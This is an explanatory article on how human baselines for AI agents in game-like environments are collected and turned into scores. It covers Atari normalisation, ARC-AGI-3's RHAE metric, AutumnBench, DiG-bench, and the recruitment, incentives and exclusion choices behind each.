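# Human baselines for AI agents in interactive environments: how they are collected and what they show about exploration

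## What is a human baseline in an interactive environment?

A human baseline is a record of how people play a game or act in a simulated world, or a number computed from that record. Researchers use it as the reference for judging an AI agent. An agent here is any program that chooses actions, such as a neural network trained for weeks on one video game, or a language model that reads the screen as text and replies with a move. Games are the usual setting because a person and a program can both play the same one.

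### How an interactive environment works

An interactive environment changes in response to what the player does, and the player has to learn its rules by acting. For example, a simple game might use a five-by-five grid with a blue cell in the bottom left corner, a yellow cell in the top right corner, and a red cell in the middle of the bottom row. Grey cells fill the middle row. Nobody tells the player what any of this means.

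An observation is what the player sees at a given moment, which in this game is the whole grid. When the player takes an action, such as pressing the right arrow, a new observation appears in which the blue cell has moved one place to the right. An action and the observation that follows it make up one step. A trajectory is the ordered record of one player's observations and actions.

Observations can omit part of the environment's state. Suppose that when the blue cell lands on the red one, a gap opens at the right-hand end of the grey row and stays open for five steps, but the screen doesn't show the countdown. A player who moves onto the red cell, leaves and then sees the gap close can't tell whether it closed because time ran out or because they left. The player could find out by staying on the red cell, but this requires a no-op, a step in which the player does nothing and the environment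 advances.

The player can also undo the last action or reset the level. A reset returns the whole level to its starting state, with the blue cell in its corner and the gap shut, though the player still remembers what happened. The level ends when the blue cell reaches the yellow one, and the next level might have two red cells, only one of which works.

Environments differ in which of these actions they offer. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes puzzle games in which nothing changes until the player acts, so waiting has no effect. The controls are at most five keys, an undo and a click on one cell of a 64-by-64 grid. AutumnBench, the set of grid worlds introduced in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), has arrow keys, clicks and a no-op, plus a reset while the player is still learning. In older video-game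 research, a reset mostly just starts a new episode, which is one play of the game from start to finish.

### Exploration, execution and practice

The quickest solution to the invented level takes eight moves: four to the right, passing over the red cell, and four up through the gap. A first-time player might well take forty. Some of those moves are exploration, which means acting to find out how the environment works or what its goal is. The rest are execution, which means using what the player already knows to reach the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation counts every action on first exposure because the total includes both. The record doesn't label each action as exploration or execution, though, and one key press can be both. A player who heads for the yellow cell on a hunch is carrying out a plan and also testing a guess about the goal.

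If the same person plays the level ten more times, the count will fall towards eight. Practised play measures almost nothing but execution. First-run play, a player's first contact with an environment, also measures how quickly the player understood it, and the two measures can rank the same players differently.

Exploration can also happen without a goal. In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) let children explore a virtual maze freely, then asked them to find a sweet in a maze with the same layout. In the preliminary data, children who had covered about 22% of the maze needed 95 steps on average to find the sweet, while the most thorough explorers, who covered up to 71%, needed 66. Exploring first seems to have helped children find the sweet in fewer steps, although the thorough explorers may simply have been better at mazes.

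### Three uses of human data

Researchers use human data to show that a task can be solved, to scale an agent's score, and to compare the agent's behaviour with people's. Each use requires different data.

A few successes are enough to show that people can solve an environment, regardless of how other testers do. The ARC Prize Foundation, for instance, considered an environment for ARC-AGI-3 only if at least two of its ten testers independently finished every level.

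A raw score means little by itself, so scaling expresses it relative to one human score for each game or level. The result depends heavily on whose score is used.

Comparing human and agent behaviour requires whole trajectories, which show where people went, what they tried, and when they gave up and started again. An agent can match a human score while playing quite differently, so final scores are enough for scaling agent scores against human performance but not for studying exploration.

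### The Atari baseline

In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) released software that lets programs play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. They included some human scores as a rough guide, each the average of five episodes by a beginner who had never played Atari games. They said these scores were not accurate human-level benchmarks. They also warned about building human scores into a scale, since people often play without trying to maximise the score and bring prior knowledge that is hard to give to a general-purpose program.

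In February 2015, Google DeepMind published DQN, the deep Q-network, and compared its scores on 49 Atari games with a human baseline. DQN is a single learning algorithm, which the researchers trained separately on each game from the screen image and the score, using about 38 days of game experience per game. The human baseline came from one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The human score is the average over those episodes. The tester could not pause, save or reload, and played with the sound off because DQN received no sound.

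Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, give the scale that became standard, the human-normalised score, on which random play counts as 0% and the tester as 100%:

> human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a bouncing ball, random play scores 1.7, the tester scored 31.8 and DQN scored 401.2, according to the raw scores that van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) reprint in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. DQN's margin over random play, divided by the tester's, is (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or about 1,327%. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of keys, doors and long detours, the tester scored 4,366.7 and DQN scored 0, which is 0% on the same measure.

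The percentage depends heavily on the denominator. In Boxing, the tester beat random play by only 4.2 points, so DQN's score of 71.8 points converts to 1,708%. A handful of such games raises DQN's mean to 241%, compared with a median of 93.5%. The choice of person matters at least as much. In the submarine game Seaquest, the 2012 beginner averaged 156 points and DeepMind's tester averaged 20,182, and both figures were published as human performance.

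Agents eventually beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of a later, larger set. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to do this, and its successor, described in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), did it within 390 million. At the console's 60 frames a second, 390 million frames is about 75 days of continuous play. The tester had two hours, and the formula doesn't account for the difference. Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Pitfall!, which are all hard to explore, were among the last games in which agents beat the benchmark.

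Well before that, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, had objected that the tester was far worse than the best human player. They converted the world records for 58 games to DeepMind's scale. The median record was about 4,400%, while Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN, had a median of about 200%. When they set the record as 100% instead, Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.2% and beat the record in two games. They also criticized the time limits. People set the records over several hours, and in an easy game such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the score mostly reflects how long the experimenter lets it run.

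This is a fair criticism of the word "superhuman". It is a weaker objection to using the tester's score as a measure of competent play, since a world record poorly represents how people ordinarily play. Replacing the tester with a champion also wouldn't help show how people learn a game, because both had already learned it.

### Studying how people play

In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) returned to first-run play. They recruited people online for four Atari games, gave each person a game that was new to them, told them only which keys to use and asked them to play for at least 15 minutes. Players scored above random play within the first minute. In three of the four games, people reached the DeepMind tester's level within the 15 minutes. In all four, they needed only a few minutes to pass what a successor of DQN had achieved after 115 hours. The comparison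 with the tester favors the newcomers slightly, because their curves show each player's best score so far and the tester's figure is an average, but this kind of scoring difference is unlikely to explain the gap between a few minutes and 115 hours. The agent also had to learn to see from scratch, as the paper acknowledges.

To find out where the speed comes from, they changed what new players knew about one of the games, Frostbite. Players with no help averaged 356 points in their first episode. Blurring the game's fish and birds so that nobody could recognise them made no significant difference (417 points). Reading the original instruction manual raised the average to 1,848, and watching an 86-second video of a decent player raised it to 1,144. People who watched the video could have copied what they saw, but those who read the manual had no play to copy. This suggests that they used the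 manual to build a world model, an internal account of the game's objects, rules and goals, and planned with it.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied which prior knowledge people rely on in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They designed a platform game with ladders, spikes, an enemy, a key and a door, then redrew it several times with the same layout and rules but with pictures that revealed less about the game. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

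| What the redrawn game hides | Average minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| What each object is | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Which surfaces can carry or be climbed | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| What each object is, and where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
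| All of these | 20 | 40 | about nine times the original |

The large jump comes when players can no longer see which things are objects. Dubey and colleagues conclude that people treat anything that stands out from the background as a sub-goal worth visiting, and that this guides their exploration more than knowing what a key is for. Knowing what objects mean still helps players guess the goal. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before trying the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. In the last version, players' paths looked almost random. Many people quit, so 20 minutes probably understates how hard it was.

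A learning agent served as a control. It played a smaller game because it could not manage the full one. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference to the agent, so the new pictures were not simply harder to process. The agent took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, which Dubey and colleagues attributed to its type of neural network.

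The Frostbite result with blurred birds is compatible with these findings, although it may seem to contradict them. Tsividis and colleagues left the water, floes and igloos recognisable. Recognising the birds also wouldn't help players predict that the birds push them around, whereas recognising a key helps players predict that it opens a door.

Prior knowledge can also make people explore less. In another small game from Dubey and colleagues, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards on the way and collected almost four times as much reward.

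Newer benchmarks have also moved towards first-run play. On its preview page for *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize complained that Atari agents ignored efficiency and never faced a truly hidden test set. ARC-AGI-3 therefore has 135 environments, most of them private, with no instructions or stated goal. It scores an agent by how many actions it needs on each level compared with people who were new to the game. AutumnBench has 43 grid worlds. A player first explores each world with no reward, then takes a test, such as spotting the moment when a rule changes. Warrier and colleagues gave it to 517 people and five AI models, and compared their actions while exploring as well as their scores.

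## How are records of human play collected?

A person can play a game for the first time only once, so anyone collecting records of first-time play has to keep recruiting new players and can't repeat a failed session with the same person.

Five recent projects recruited players in three ways. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation paid members of the public to come to a test centre in San Francisco. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) invited puzzle enthusiasts to play 70 text games with hidden rules and goals. The other three projects used Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Warrier and colleagues recruited their AutumnBench players there. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) had people play 100 short games adapted from popular phone and computer games. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026)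 asked people to say their thoughts aloud while playing the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games.

| Project | Players | Time limit per game | Plays that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public | A request to stop at 20 minutes, a cutoff at 30 | Over 30 actions and under 30 minutes |
| AutumnBench | 517 people on Prolific | None while exploring | Those of people who passed the screening |
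| Think-aloud study | 64 people on Prolific | 60 minutes | Completed games only |
| AI GameStore | 106 people on Prolific | 2 minutes | One episode per person and game |
| DiG-bench | Invited puzzle solvers | None, but each level limits the number of steps | First attempts only |

### Finding the players

The Foundation used the ARC-AGI-3 recordings partly to design the games. For its previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, it had tested hundreds of people at a time, with two or three months between sessions. For ARC-AGI-3, it ran small 90-minute sessions on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Designers could watch replays of people getting stuck, change the game and test it on someone new. The Foundation tested 414 candidate environments this way to arrive at the final 135.

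The benchmark's human data come from the same plays used to select its games, so they slightly overstate how well people do. A game needed at least two solvers out of ten players to be included. If only 15% of the public could finish a game, it would still pass about 46% of the time, and its recorded solve rate would then be at least 20%. With only one solver, it would go back to its designer.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 players, while *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize post that came with the public data, reports 458. Neither explains the difference, which might come from excluded sessions or a different closing date.

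These players varied in age, education, income and occupation, but the Foundation didn't try to match the general population. All of them could get to a San Francisco test centre on a weekday. The Prolific studies recruited people who do online tasks for money. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which none of the five projects used.

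This limits claims about how people in general explore, but it hardly matters for showing that people can solve a game, which is all that Battleday and colleagues wanted to show. They looked for people who enjoy puzzles, through academics, students and puzzle-solving communities, and did not try to draw general conclusions about human behaviour.

### What players know before the first move

ARC Prize's first large set of human data came from the web. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports over 1,200 people and more than 3,900 plays. That averages more than three plays per person, and only three games were available, so some people were clearly replaying them. The most persistent practised until they reached the minimum number of moves. ARC Prize could identify the first run on each account, but it couldn't tell whether the person had already played without logging in. It used the web data to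 see how much action counts vary and planned a controlled study for the official scores.

In the test centre, each person got one attempt at each environment and could not return to a level they had finished. Staff told players which actions were available, gave them the same short prompt that agents receive, and never mentioned ARC Prize or AI testing.

This is good evidence that each play was a first run of that game, but it usually wasn't the player's first game of that kind. People got through about nine environments in an average session. By the ninth, they had probably noticed that the first level is an easy introduction and that later levels build on earlier ones, so they would need to explore less. Comparing people's first game of the day with their last would show how much less.

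AutumnBench players had a similar advantage. Each person solved five problems of the same type, and these came from five different worlds because each world has only one problem of each type. Although every world was new to them, players soon became familiar with the type of test, which a tutorial had also explained beforehand. Someone who knows that a rule will change will probably explore differently from someone who expects to have to reach a target.

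The AI GameStore games are the most likely to be familiar to players. To check that the adaptations were faithful, Ying and colleagues had 25 people play an adapted game and then watch one clip of the original and one of an unrelated game. On a scale of 0 to 100, these people rated the similarity of the mechanics at 85.6 for the original and 16.8 for the unrelated game. Because the adaptations are so close to the originals, anyone who had played Angry Birds or a water-sorting puzzle on their phone arrived with practice. Some participants in the main experiment had surely played the original games, although they were new to the adaptations.

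### Pay and time pressure

ARC-AGI-3 players received between $115 and $140 for the session, plus $5 for each environment they solved. The benchmark scores the number of actions, but players earned nothing extra for using fewer. Some players still reset a level after finding a solution and solved it again in fewer moves. These resets had little to do with learning how the game works, so anyone who treats resets as a sign of exploration has to separate them out.

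The bonus also gave players a reason to give up on a baffling game, since they could use the time to earn $5 on an easier one. The recorded times fit this explanation. The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes and the median failed attempt took 5.9, so at least half of the failures came long before players were asked to stop at 20 minutes. Some of these players may have reached the end of their session, but most seem to have quit. A solve rate from these records therefore reflects patience as well as ability.

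Liu and colleagues' think-aloud study set up nearly the opposite incentive. They told participants to expect about 20 minutes per game, allowed up to 60 and promised to pay for the extra time. Giving up on a game ended the session, so the player could not play the remaining games. This gave stuck players a reason to keep trying, whereas those in San Francisco had a reason to move on. Both groups played the same 25 public games, but any comparison of how long people persist would have to allow for this difference.

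Ying and colleagues gave each participant ten randomly chosen games and 120 seconds on each, with no second session. The limit applied even to the 55 games that are turn-based or puzzle-like, where players can normally think before moving without penalty. The researchers deliberately chose games that people can pick up quickly, and the design is a cheap way to get scores from about ten people per game. But it's a poor way to study exploration, because a player who spends the first 90 seconds finding out how everything works will mostly look like a weak player.

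AutumnBench lets players explore until they feel ready for the test. While they explore, the screen advances three to eight times a second, depending on the world, and each step without input becomes a no-op. A person who stops to think for five seconds therefore produces 15 to 40 no-ops. Some no-ops may instead come from waiting deliberately to see what the world does by itself, but the actions alone don't distinguish this from stopping to think.

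Time pressure was lowest in DiG-bench. Battleday and colleagues told players to take their time and encouraged them to make notes with pen and paper. Some plays lasted more than an hour without a break. One player wrote that "during dinner I was trying to figure out how to solve the puzzles". A count of steps doesn't include that thinking, so someone who works out a rule away from the screen will seem to have discovered it with very little experimentation.

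### Which plays count

The ARC Prize Foundation counted a play as an attempt if it had more than 30 actions and lasted less than 30 minutes. This gave 2,893 attempts and 427.9 hours of play. The action threshold excludes people who pressed a few keys and left. It's unlikely to exclude many successes, because each environment has at least six levels and the later ones can take dozens of actions. It therefore raises the apparent solve rate slightly.

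The Foundation also removed whole sessions in which people rushed through the environments with little effort, abandoning hard ones to try more of the easy ones. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes this to a misinterpretation of the incentives, but these people seem to have understood them correctly, since skipping hard games is a sensible way to earn money when each solve pays $5 and the session lasts 90 minutes.

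It is still reasonable to leave such sessions out, since people who barely try are poor evidence of how people learn. But quitting early was also common in the sessions that the Foundation kept. The paper describes the behaviour that led to exclusion but gives no threshold for it and no count of the sessions removed, so readers can't tell how much the exclusion improved the human results. The totals also don't quite match, since 2,893 attempts is about six per participant, while an average session included about nine environments. Plays that were too short to count might explain some of the difference.

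Warrier and colleagues did most of their filtering at the start. They screened out colour-blind people, since the game is made of coloured cells, and anyone who failed attention or comprehension checks. They then distributed the problems evenly to get 20 attempts at each. The results still varied a great deal, which they attributed largely to differences in effort. They kept these attempts and accounted for this variation when they calculated the human score.

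The think-aloud study was the most selective. Participants had to beat a practice game within ten minutes before they could play the real games. Liu and colleagues then kept only the games that players completed, which left 144 games from 64 people, or about six per environment.

In the Foundation's own data for these environments, only 145 of the 342 public plays (42%) ended in a solve. The think-aloud players may well have done better, because they had more time and had already beaten a practice game, but the researchers probably still dropped a substantial share of the games that people started.

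Records of completed games are enough for some purposes. They show how a player got from confusion to a solution, and Liu and colleagues often compare them with successful plays by agents, which is the appropriate comparison. But they can't show how people explore when they fail to solve a game. The harder the game, the more its records come from unusually able or stubborn players.

### What the records contain

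ARC Prize has released all 342 of those plays as step-by-step replays, covering the 25 public environments. Most environments have between 10 and 15 plays. One environment, lp85, has 54, for no stated reason. All 10 players of r11l solved it, while 2 of the 14 players of bp35 did.

Replays can show where people get stuck, which a solve rate can't. In cd82, for example, 8 of 11 players finished the game, and most of those who got past the second level went on to complete it. ARC Prize takes this to mean that the game is hard to get started in but not especially hard overall. With 11 players this is only suggestive, but designers can act on this kind of pattern.

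The other 110 environments remain private. The Foundation deliberately made the public ones easier for both people and AI, so outside researchers can study replays of only the easier games. People playing the private games may explore for longer, reset more often or give up sooner.

Replays also don't record why a player acted. Liu and colleagues point out that a player who keeps pushing the same object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or acting on a mistaken belief.

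Ying and colleagues made a full recording of the play and saved the score twice a second, which is enough to plot each player's progress. They have published the human data for ten of their 100 games. Battleday and colleagues asked players to describe how they thought a game worked after finishing it. These descriptions show what players ended up believing, but may leave out earlier mistaken ideas, which people easily forget once they know the answer.

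Liu and colleagues had players speak during play to record those wrong turns as they happened, and matched the audio to 136,876 actions. After about ten seconds without speech, an on-screen message reminded the player to keep talking. The message gave no advice about the game and disappeared when the player spoke.

### Does talking change how people play?

Thinking aloud might change how people play, in more than one way. Putting a hunch into words can expose a gap in it and prompt the player to run a test they would otherwise have skipped. Talking also takes attention away from the game. Reminders to keep talking may discourage long silent thought, and a player with nothing to say can always press a key and describe what happens.

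The instructions probably add to this. Liu and colleagues told players that a detailed explanation mattered more than a quick finish. Explaining thoughts in detail seems more likely than just reporting them to make a casual player methodical.

The best check would be a silent group playing under the same conditions, but the nearest available substitute is the test-centre data. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about an AI agent that plays ARC-AGI-3, gives the human reference for the 25 public games as 17,135 actions in total, or about 685 per game. The think-aloud players averaged about 951 actions per completed game, 39% more.

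This comparison is crude. The reference is based on roughly the median player on each level, and a few very long games can pull an average well above a median. The think-aloud players also had more time, and some games contributed more plays than others. These differences could plausibly explain the whole gap, so there is no clear evidence that thinking aloud makes people use many more actions. It might still change what people use their actions for, which the totals don't measure. Any distortion would most likely be in how often people appear to test explicit hypotheses, because the instructions encouraged them to state their ideas.

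The commentary is also incomplete, since a player may know a rule without ever mentioning it. Participants sometimes explained a discovery at length, but when they only let out an exclamation, the researchers had to infer from later actions what they had understood.

### How the protocols compare with reporting standards

Most AI benchmarks disclose far less about their human participants than these projects do. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that work with images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for participants.

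Stricter standards exist for other kinds of test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires reports to state the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It also covers the conditions of the human test, including what resources people could use, and any differences from the test that the AI took.

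The AutumnBench, AI GameStore and think-aloud papers report how many participants the researchers recruited through Prolific. The ARC Prize Foundation also gives a number, but it describes its players only as members of the public and doesn't explain how it recruited them. All four projects describe the testing conditions in reasonable detail. Battleday and colleagues are clear about recruitment and the use of pen and paper, but their methods section doesn't give the number of players. This weakens their main human result, that at least one person beat each game on a first attempt. The result would hold whether one in three players succeeded or one in 300, but the second rate would suggest that the game is much harder for people.

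For all five projects, it is harder to assess what happened between recruiting people and counting their plays. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers register their exclusion criteria before a study begins, define violations with examples and publish a diagram showing how many people remained at each stage. The paper's reason is that flexible exclusion rules and undocumented decisions are a major cause of false positives and failed replications. Its guidelines are for experiments that randomly assign people to groups, which none of the five projects did, but the risk is the same when researchers remove players after seeing how they played.

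The think-aloud study's entry rule works well because everyone had the same practice game and ten-minute limit. The ARC-AGI-3 rule on low effort is weaker because another team could easily read the description and judge low effort differently.

Even when the exclusion rule is clear, readers need to know how many people were excluded or dropped out. The think-aloud study's 64 participants are the people who completed games, and how typical they are depends on how many others failed the practice game or gave up later. If nearly everyone got through, the 64 are fairly ordinary Prolific users, but if only one in five did, they are unusually good at this sort of game and may be unusually good at exploring too.

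## Which human does the baseline number describe?

Suppose ten people try one level of a new game. Five finish it, in 18, 22, 30, 41 and 90 actions, and the other five give up. An agent then finishes in 45 actions, which is two and a half times as many as the fastest person and half as many as the slowest finisher. It also does better than the five who gave up.

To score agents against people, a benchmark has to pick one human result as its reference. AutumnBench, ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench all label that result "human", but they pick it differently. AutumnBench uses a good player, ARC-AGI-3 uses the median player among those who succeeded, and DiG-bench reports only that at least one person succeeded.

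### AutumnBench's aggregate player

Warrier and colleagues wanted AutumnBench's human score to represent the "average engaged human". A plain average of the 20 attempts at each problem would have included people who clicked through without trying, so the researchers used the 80th-percentile score on each problem, which is roughly the fourth- or fifth-best attempt. They treated these scores as the results of one aggregate player, whose score over the whole benchmark is 90.2%.

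Whether this player is average depends on how many people weren't trying. If 60% of the attempts were half-hearted and all scored below the rest, the 80th percentile overall would be the median of the serious attempts. If only 20% were half-hearted, the 80th percentile would be better than three-quarters of the serious attempts. The participants had already passed attention and comprehension checks, so 20% seems more likely than 60%, and the aggregate player is probably good even compared with people who made a serious attempt.

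Nobody scored 90.2%. Each person attempted five problems of a single type, so the aggregate combines different people's successes. This matters most for pass-or-fail problems, which make up two of the three types. Five successes in 20 attempts are enough to give the aggregate player full marks on a problem, although the average score is only 25%. In one of these types, players choose the missing part of a picture from six options. If all 20 people guessed at random, there would still be a 23% chance of at least five correct answers.

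The AI models made one attempt at each problem, so their scores did not benefit from selection. If every problem were pass-or-fail and every person had a 36% chance of solving it, the aggregate player would score about 90%, while an agent with the same chance would score about 36%. Problems vary in difficulty, and the real participants probably succeeded more often than this. Still, part of the gap between 90.2% and a model's score comes from comparing a selected attempt with a single one. The average over all 20 attempts would be a useful second figure, even if it included the half-hearted ones.

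### How ARC-AGI-3 calculates a score

ARC-AGI-3 scores agents on how many actions they need. Its metric, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), compares an agent with people one level at a time. Let *h* be the human baseline for a level and *a* the number of actions the agent took to complete it. The score for that level is

> level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. If a game has *n* levels, the agent completes the first *k*, and S₁ to Sₖ are its level scores, then

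> weighted average = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + k × Sₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)
>
> limit = (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)
>
> game score = the smaller of the two

The limit stops an agent from using very fast play on early levels to make up for levels it never reached. In a game with five levels, an agent that completes four can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The benchmark score is the mean over all games.

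The formulas in *ARC-AGI-3* use a five-level game as their example, but every real game has at least six levels. The last level counts for 6/21 (29%) of a six-level game and 10/55 (18%) of a ten-level one.

The baseline *h* is what the ARC Prize Foundation calls the upper median. For each level, the foundation ranks everyone who completed it by number of actions and uses the middle person's count. If the number of finishers is even, it uses the higher of the two middle counts, so the player with the third-fewest actions sets the baseline whether four or five people finish.

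In the example at the start of this section, the upper median is 30 actions. The agent took 45, so it scores (30/45)², or 44%. The person who took 90 actions would score (30/90)², or 11%, despite having solved a level that half of the group could not. The agent's score would be very different with another person as the baseline:

| Human used as the baseline | Actions | Score of an agent that takes 45 |
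|---|---|---|
| Fastest finisher | 18 | 16% |
| Second-fastest finisher | 22 | 24% |
| Median finisher | 30 | 44% |
| Average of the finishers | 40.2 | 80% |
| Slowest finisher | 90 | 115% (the cap) |

To save money, the Foundation also stops an agent in official runs once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, which here is 150. Any level an agent completes within that limit therefore earns at least 4%.

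### Where the 1.15 cap applies

The Foundation's documents are inconsistent about the cap. The equation in the paper caps the ratio *h*/*a* and then squares the result, which would allow a level score of up to 1.15², or 132%. But the text just above the equation gives the maximum as 115%.

ARC Prize's official documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, squares the ratio and then caps the score at 1.15. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a harness for agents that play unfamiliar games, gives the same formula. Capping after squaring is therefore the better reading, and the formula above uses it. With a baseline of 30 actions, an agent reaches the maximum score at 27 actions, and using fewer does not raise the score.

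The difference affects how far good levels can make up for a bad one. Suppose an agent reaches the cap on the first four levels of a five-level game. If the cap applies after squaring, the agent needs to score 70% on the last level to get 100% for the game, so it can use up to about 20% more actions than the baseline on that level. Under the equation printed in the paper, it needs only 35.5% and can use up to about 68% more.

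In either case, an agent can get a perfect score without matching the baseline on every level. ARC Prize wrote otherwise in the post that announced the higher cap. Its claim was true under the old cap of 100%, when nothing could offset a slow level.

### Why the baseline changed in 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, *h* was the second-lowest action count on each level. On 14 April, ARC Prize switched to the median and raised the cap from 1.0 to 1.15, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The April version of the paper uses the new definition in its scoring section, but a later section still describes the baseline as the second-best playthrough. Comparing scores from different months therefore requires checking which rule was used to calculate them.

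One reason for the switch was that a second-best baseline can depend on luck. In at least one level, players couldn't work out the shortest route at the start, and an early choice could rule out the lowest possible action count. If two of ten people happen to choose correctly, the second-best score is a lucky one, and everyone who chooses wrongly loses points however well they play afterwards. The median is much less sensitive to one or two lucky runs.

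ARC Prize changed the cap for a different reason. It noticed that a player could comfortably beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%, because beating the baseline earned no extra credit. It chose a cap of 1.15 to give some credit for efficient play while limiting the effect of a freak result. Without a cap, an agent that found a two-action exploit in a level with a baseline of 20 actions would be ten times as efficient as the baseline, and that level would dominate the game's score.

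In the worked example, the switch raises the agent's score from 24% to 44%, and both changes together raise the average score of the five human finishers from 58% to 79%. Yet ARC Prize reports that the changes added only about half a percentage point to the scores of both people and AI. The small gain makes sense for AI, because the best model at launch scored 0.5%, and a new baseline doesn't raise the score on levels that an agent never completes. The small gain for people is harder to explain, unless their action counts were much closer together than in the example.

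Part of the answer may be that the two rules often pick the same person. When two or three people complete a level, the upper median is the second-fastest, the same person the old rule used. This happens most often on the late levels of hard games, and those carry the most weight.

### Who is missing from the median

ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the baseline as the median action count among players who completed the level. This median excludes people who gave up or ran out of time. In the worked example, the median finisher ranks third out of ten players, well above the middle of the whole group.

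Fewer players also complete the later levels of a game. Thirteen people played su15, a public game with nine levels. At least ten completed level 1, six completed level 4, and only three completed level 5, all of whom went on to finish the game. If the baseline comes from these plays, it describes the sixth- or seventh-fastest of 13 people on level 1 and the second-fastest of three on levels 5 to 9, which make up 78% of the game score.

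This probably makes the baseline harder to match, because people who get that far tend to be better at the game and slow players often quit before finishing. Someone who would have needed 200 actions but quit after 60 has no effect on the median.

Including every player would create a different problem. Players who never finish have no action count, so the only sensible place to rank them is behind all the finishers. In 15 of the 25 public games, fewer than half of the players completed the last level, so the median player would have no action count to compare an agent with. Using only finishers is a reasonable solution, as long as readers don't mistake the median finisher for the median player.

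The games are also selected, since each needs at least two solvers to be included. This makes the benchmark easier for people than a random set of its designers' ideas would be, but it doesn't directly affect how many actions a finisher needs. A hard game with two fast solvers is still included and gets a demanding baseline.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize calls ARC-AGI-3 "100% solvable by humans", meaning that for each game, at least two people from a panel of about ten completed every level on their first attempt. ARC Prize says that five or more typically did, which is true of 16 of the 25 public games. Two of the others, bp35 and sp80, had only two solvers each, out of 14 and 12 players.

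The 100% is a share of games. Only 145 of the 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%, succeeded. The game lp85 lowers this rate a little because it has 54 attempts and a low solve rate, but the average solve rate across the 25 games is still only 45%. The rate is probably lower in the private games, which are harder.

No evidence shows that any one person could solve all 135 games, since each tester tried only a handful and different people solved different ones. The claim is closer to saying that someone could solve each game than that people in general can solve them.

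The selection rule also guarantees the result, so the result can't show how well people do on average. It does rule out the possibility that agents fail because the games are broken or impossible, which has to be settled before anyone can learn much from a low AI score.

Human performance is often also reported as a score of 100%. Zeng and colleagues draw it as a line at 100 on a chart of RHAE scores and note that it is 100 "by construction". The formula gives 100% to any agent whose action counts all equal the baseline, so the line would be in the same place if the testers had taken twice as many actions. The line doesn't conflict with a 42% solve rate, because the two measure different things.

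In the same paper, Zeng and colleagues list people at 100% on DiG-bench, which means that at least one person beat each game. For MazeBench, a three-dimensional puzzle world with 256 rooms and 100 gems, they use 29 gems, the median of the 50 best human entries. The three best players collected 80 gems each, and the fiftieth collected 7. The median player in this group is a keen player from the top of a leaderboard on which recorded playing times range from under an hour to 286 hours. An agent that collects 30 gems passes the human baseline on MazeBench with less than half the best players' total, while an agent that solves 99% of DiG-bench is still below the human baseline there.

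### Objections to the metric

ARC-AGI-3's scoring drew sharp criticism on internet forums. One critic argued that the Foundation had designed the metric to give people high scores and agents low ones. The complaints concern the squared penalty, the noisy baseline, the limit on superhuman scores and the lack of a figure for the average person.

A linear score would give 50% to an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person. The Foundation considers this too generous, so it squares the ratio, which lowers the score to 25%. Squaring also widens the differences between scores near the baseline and narrows those far from it. An agent that takes 1.2 times the baseline number of actions scores 31 points below one that matches the baseline, instead of 17, whereas the difference between taking four and five times the baseline number is about 2 points instead of 5. The critic is right that the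 metric is most informative near human level. This was a drawback when every model scored below 1%, but it matters less for agents that finish most games.

Squaring can also change which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent completes every level of every game with twice the baseline number of actions, and another matches the baseline in 30% of the games but completes no levels in the rest. A linear score would give the first agent 50% and the second 30%, while RHAE gives them 25% and 30%. Many people would say the agent that can finish every game has learned more, and the paper's argument for squaring doesn't cover this kind of case.

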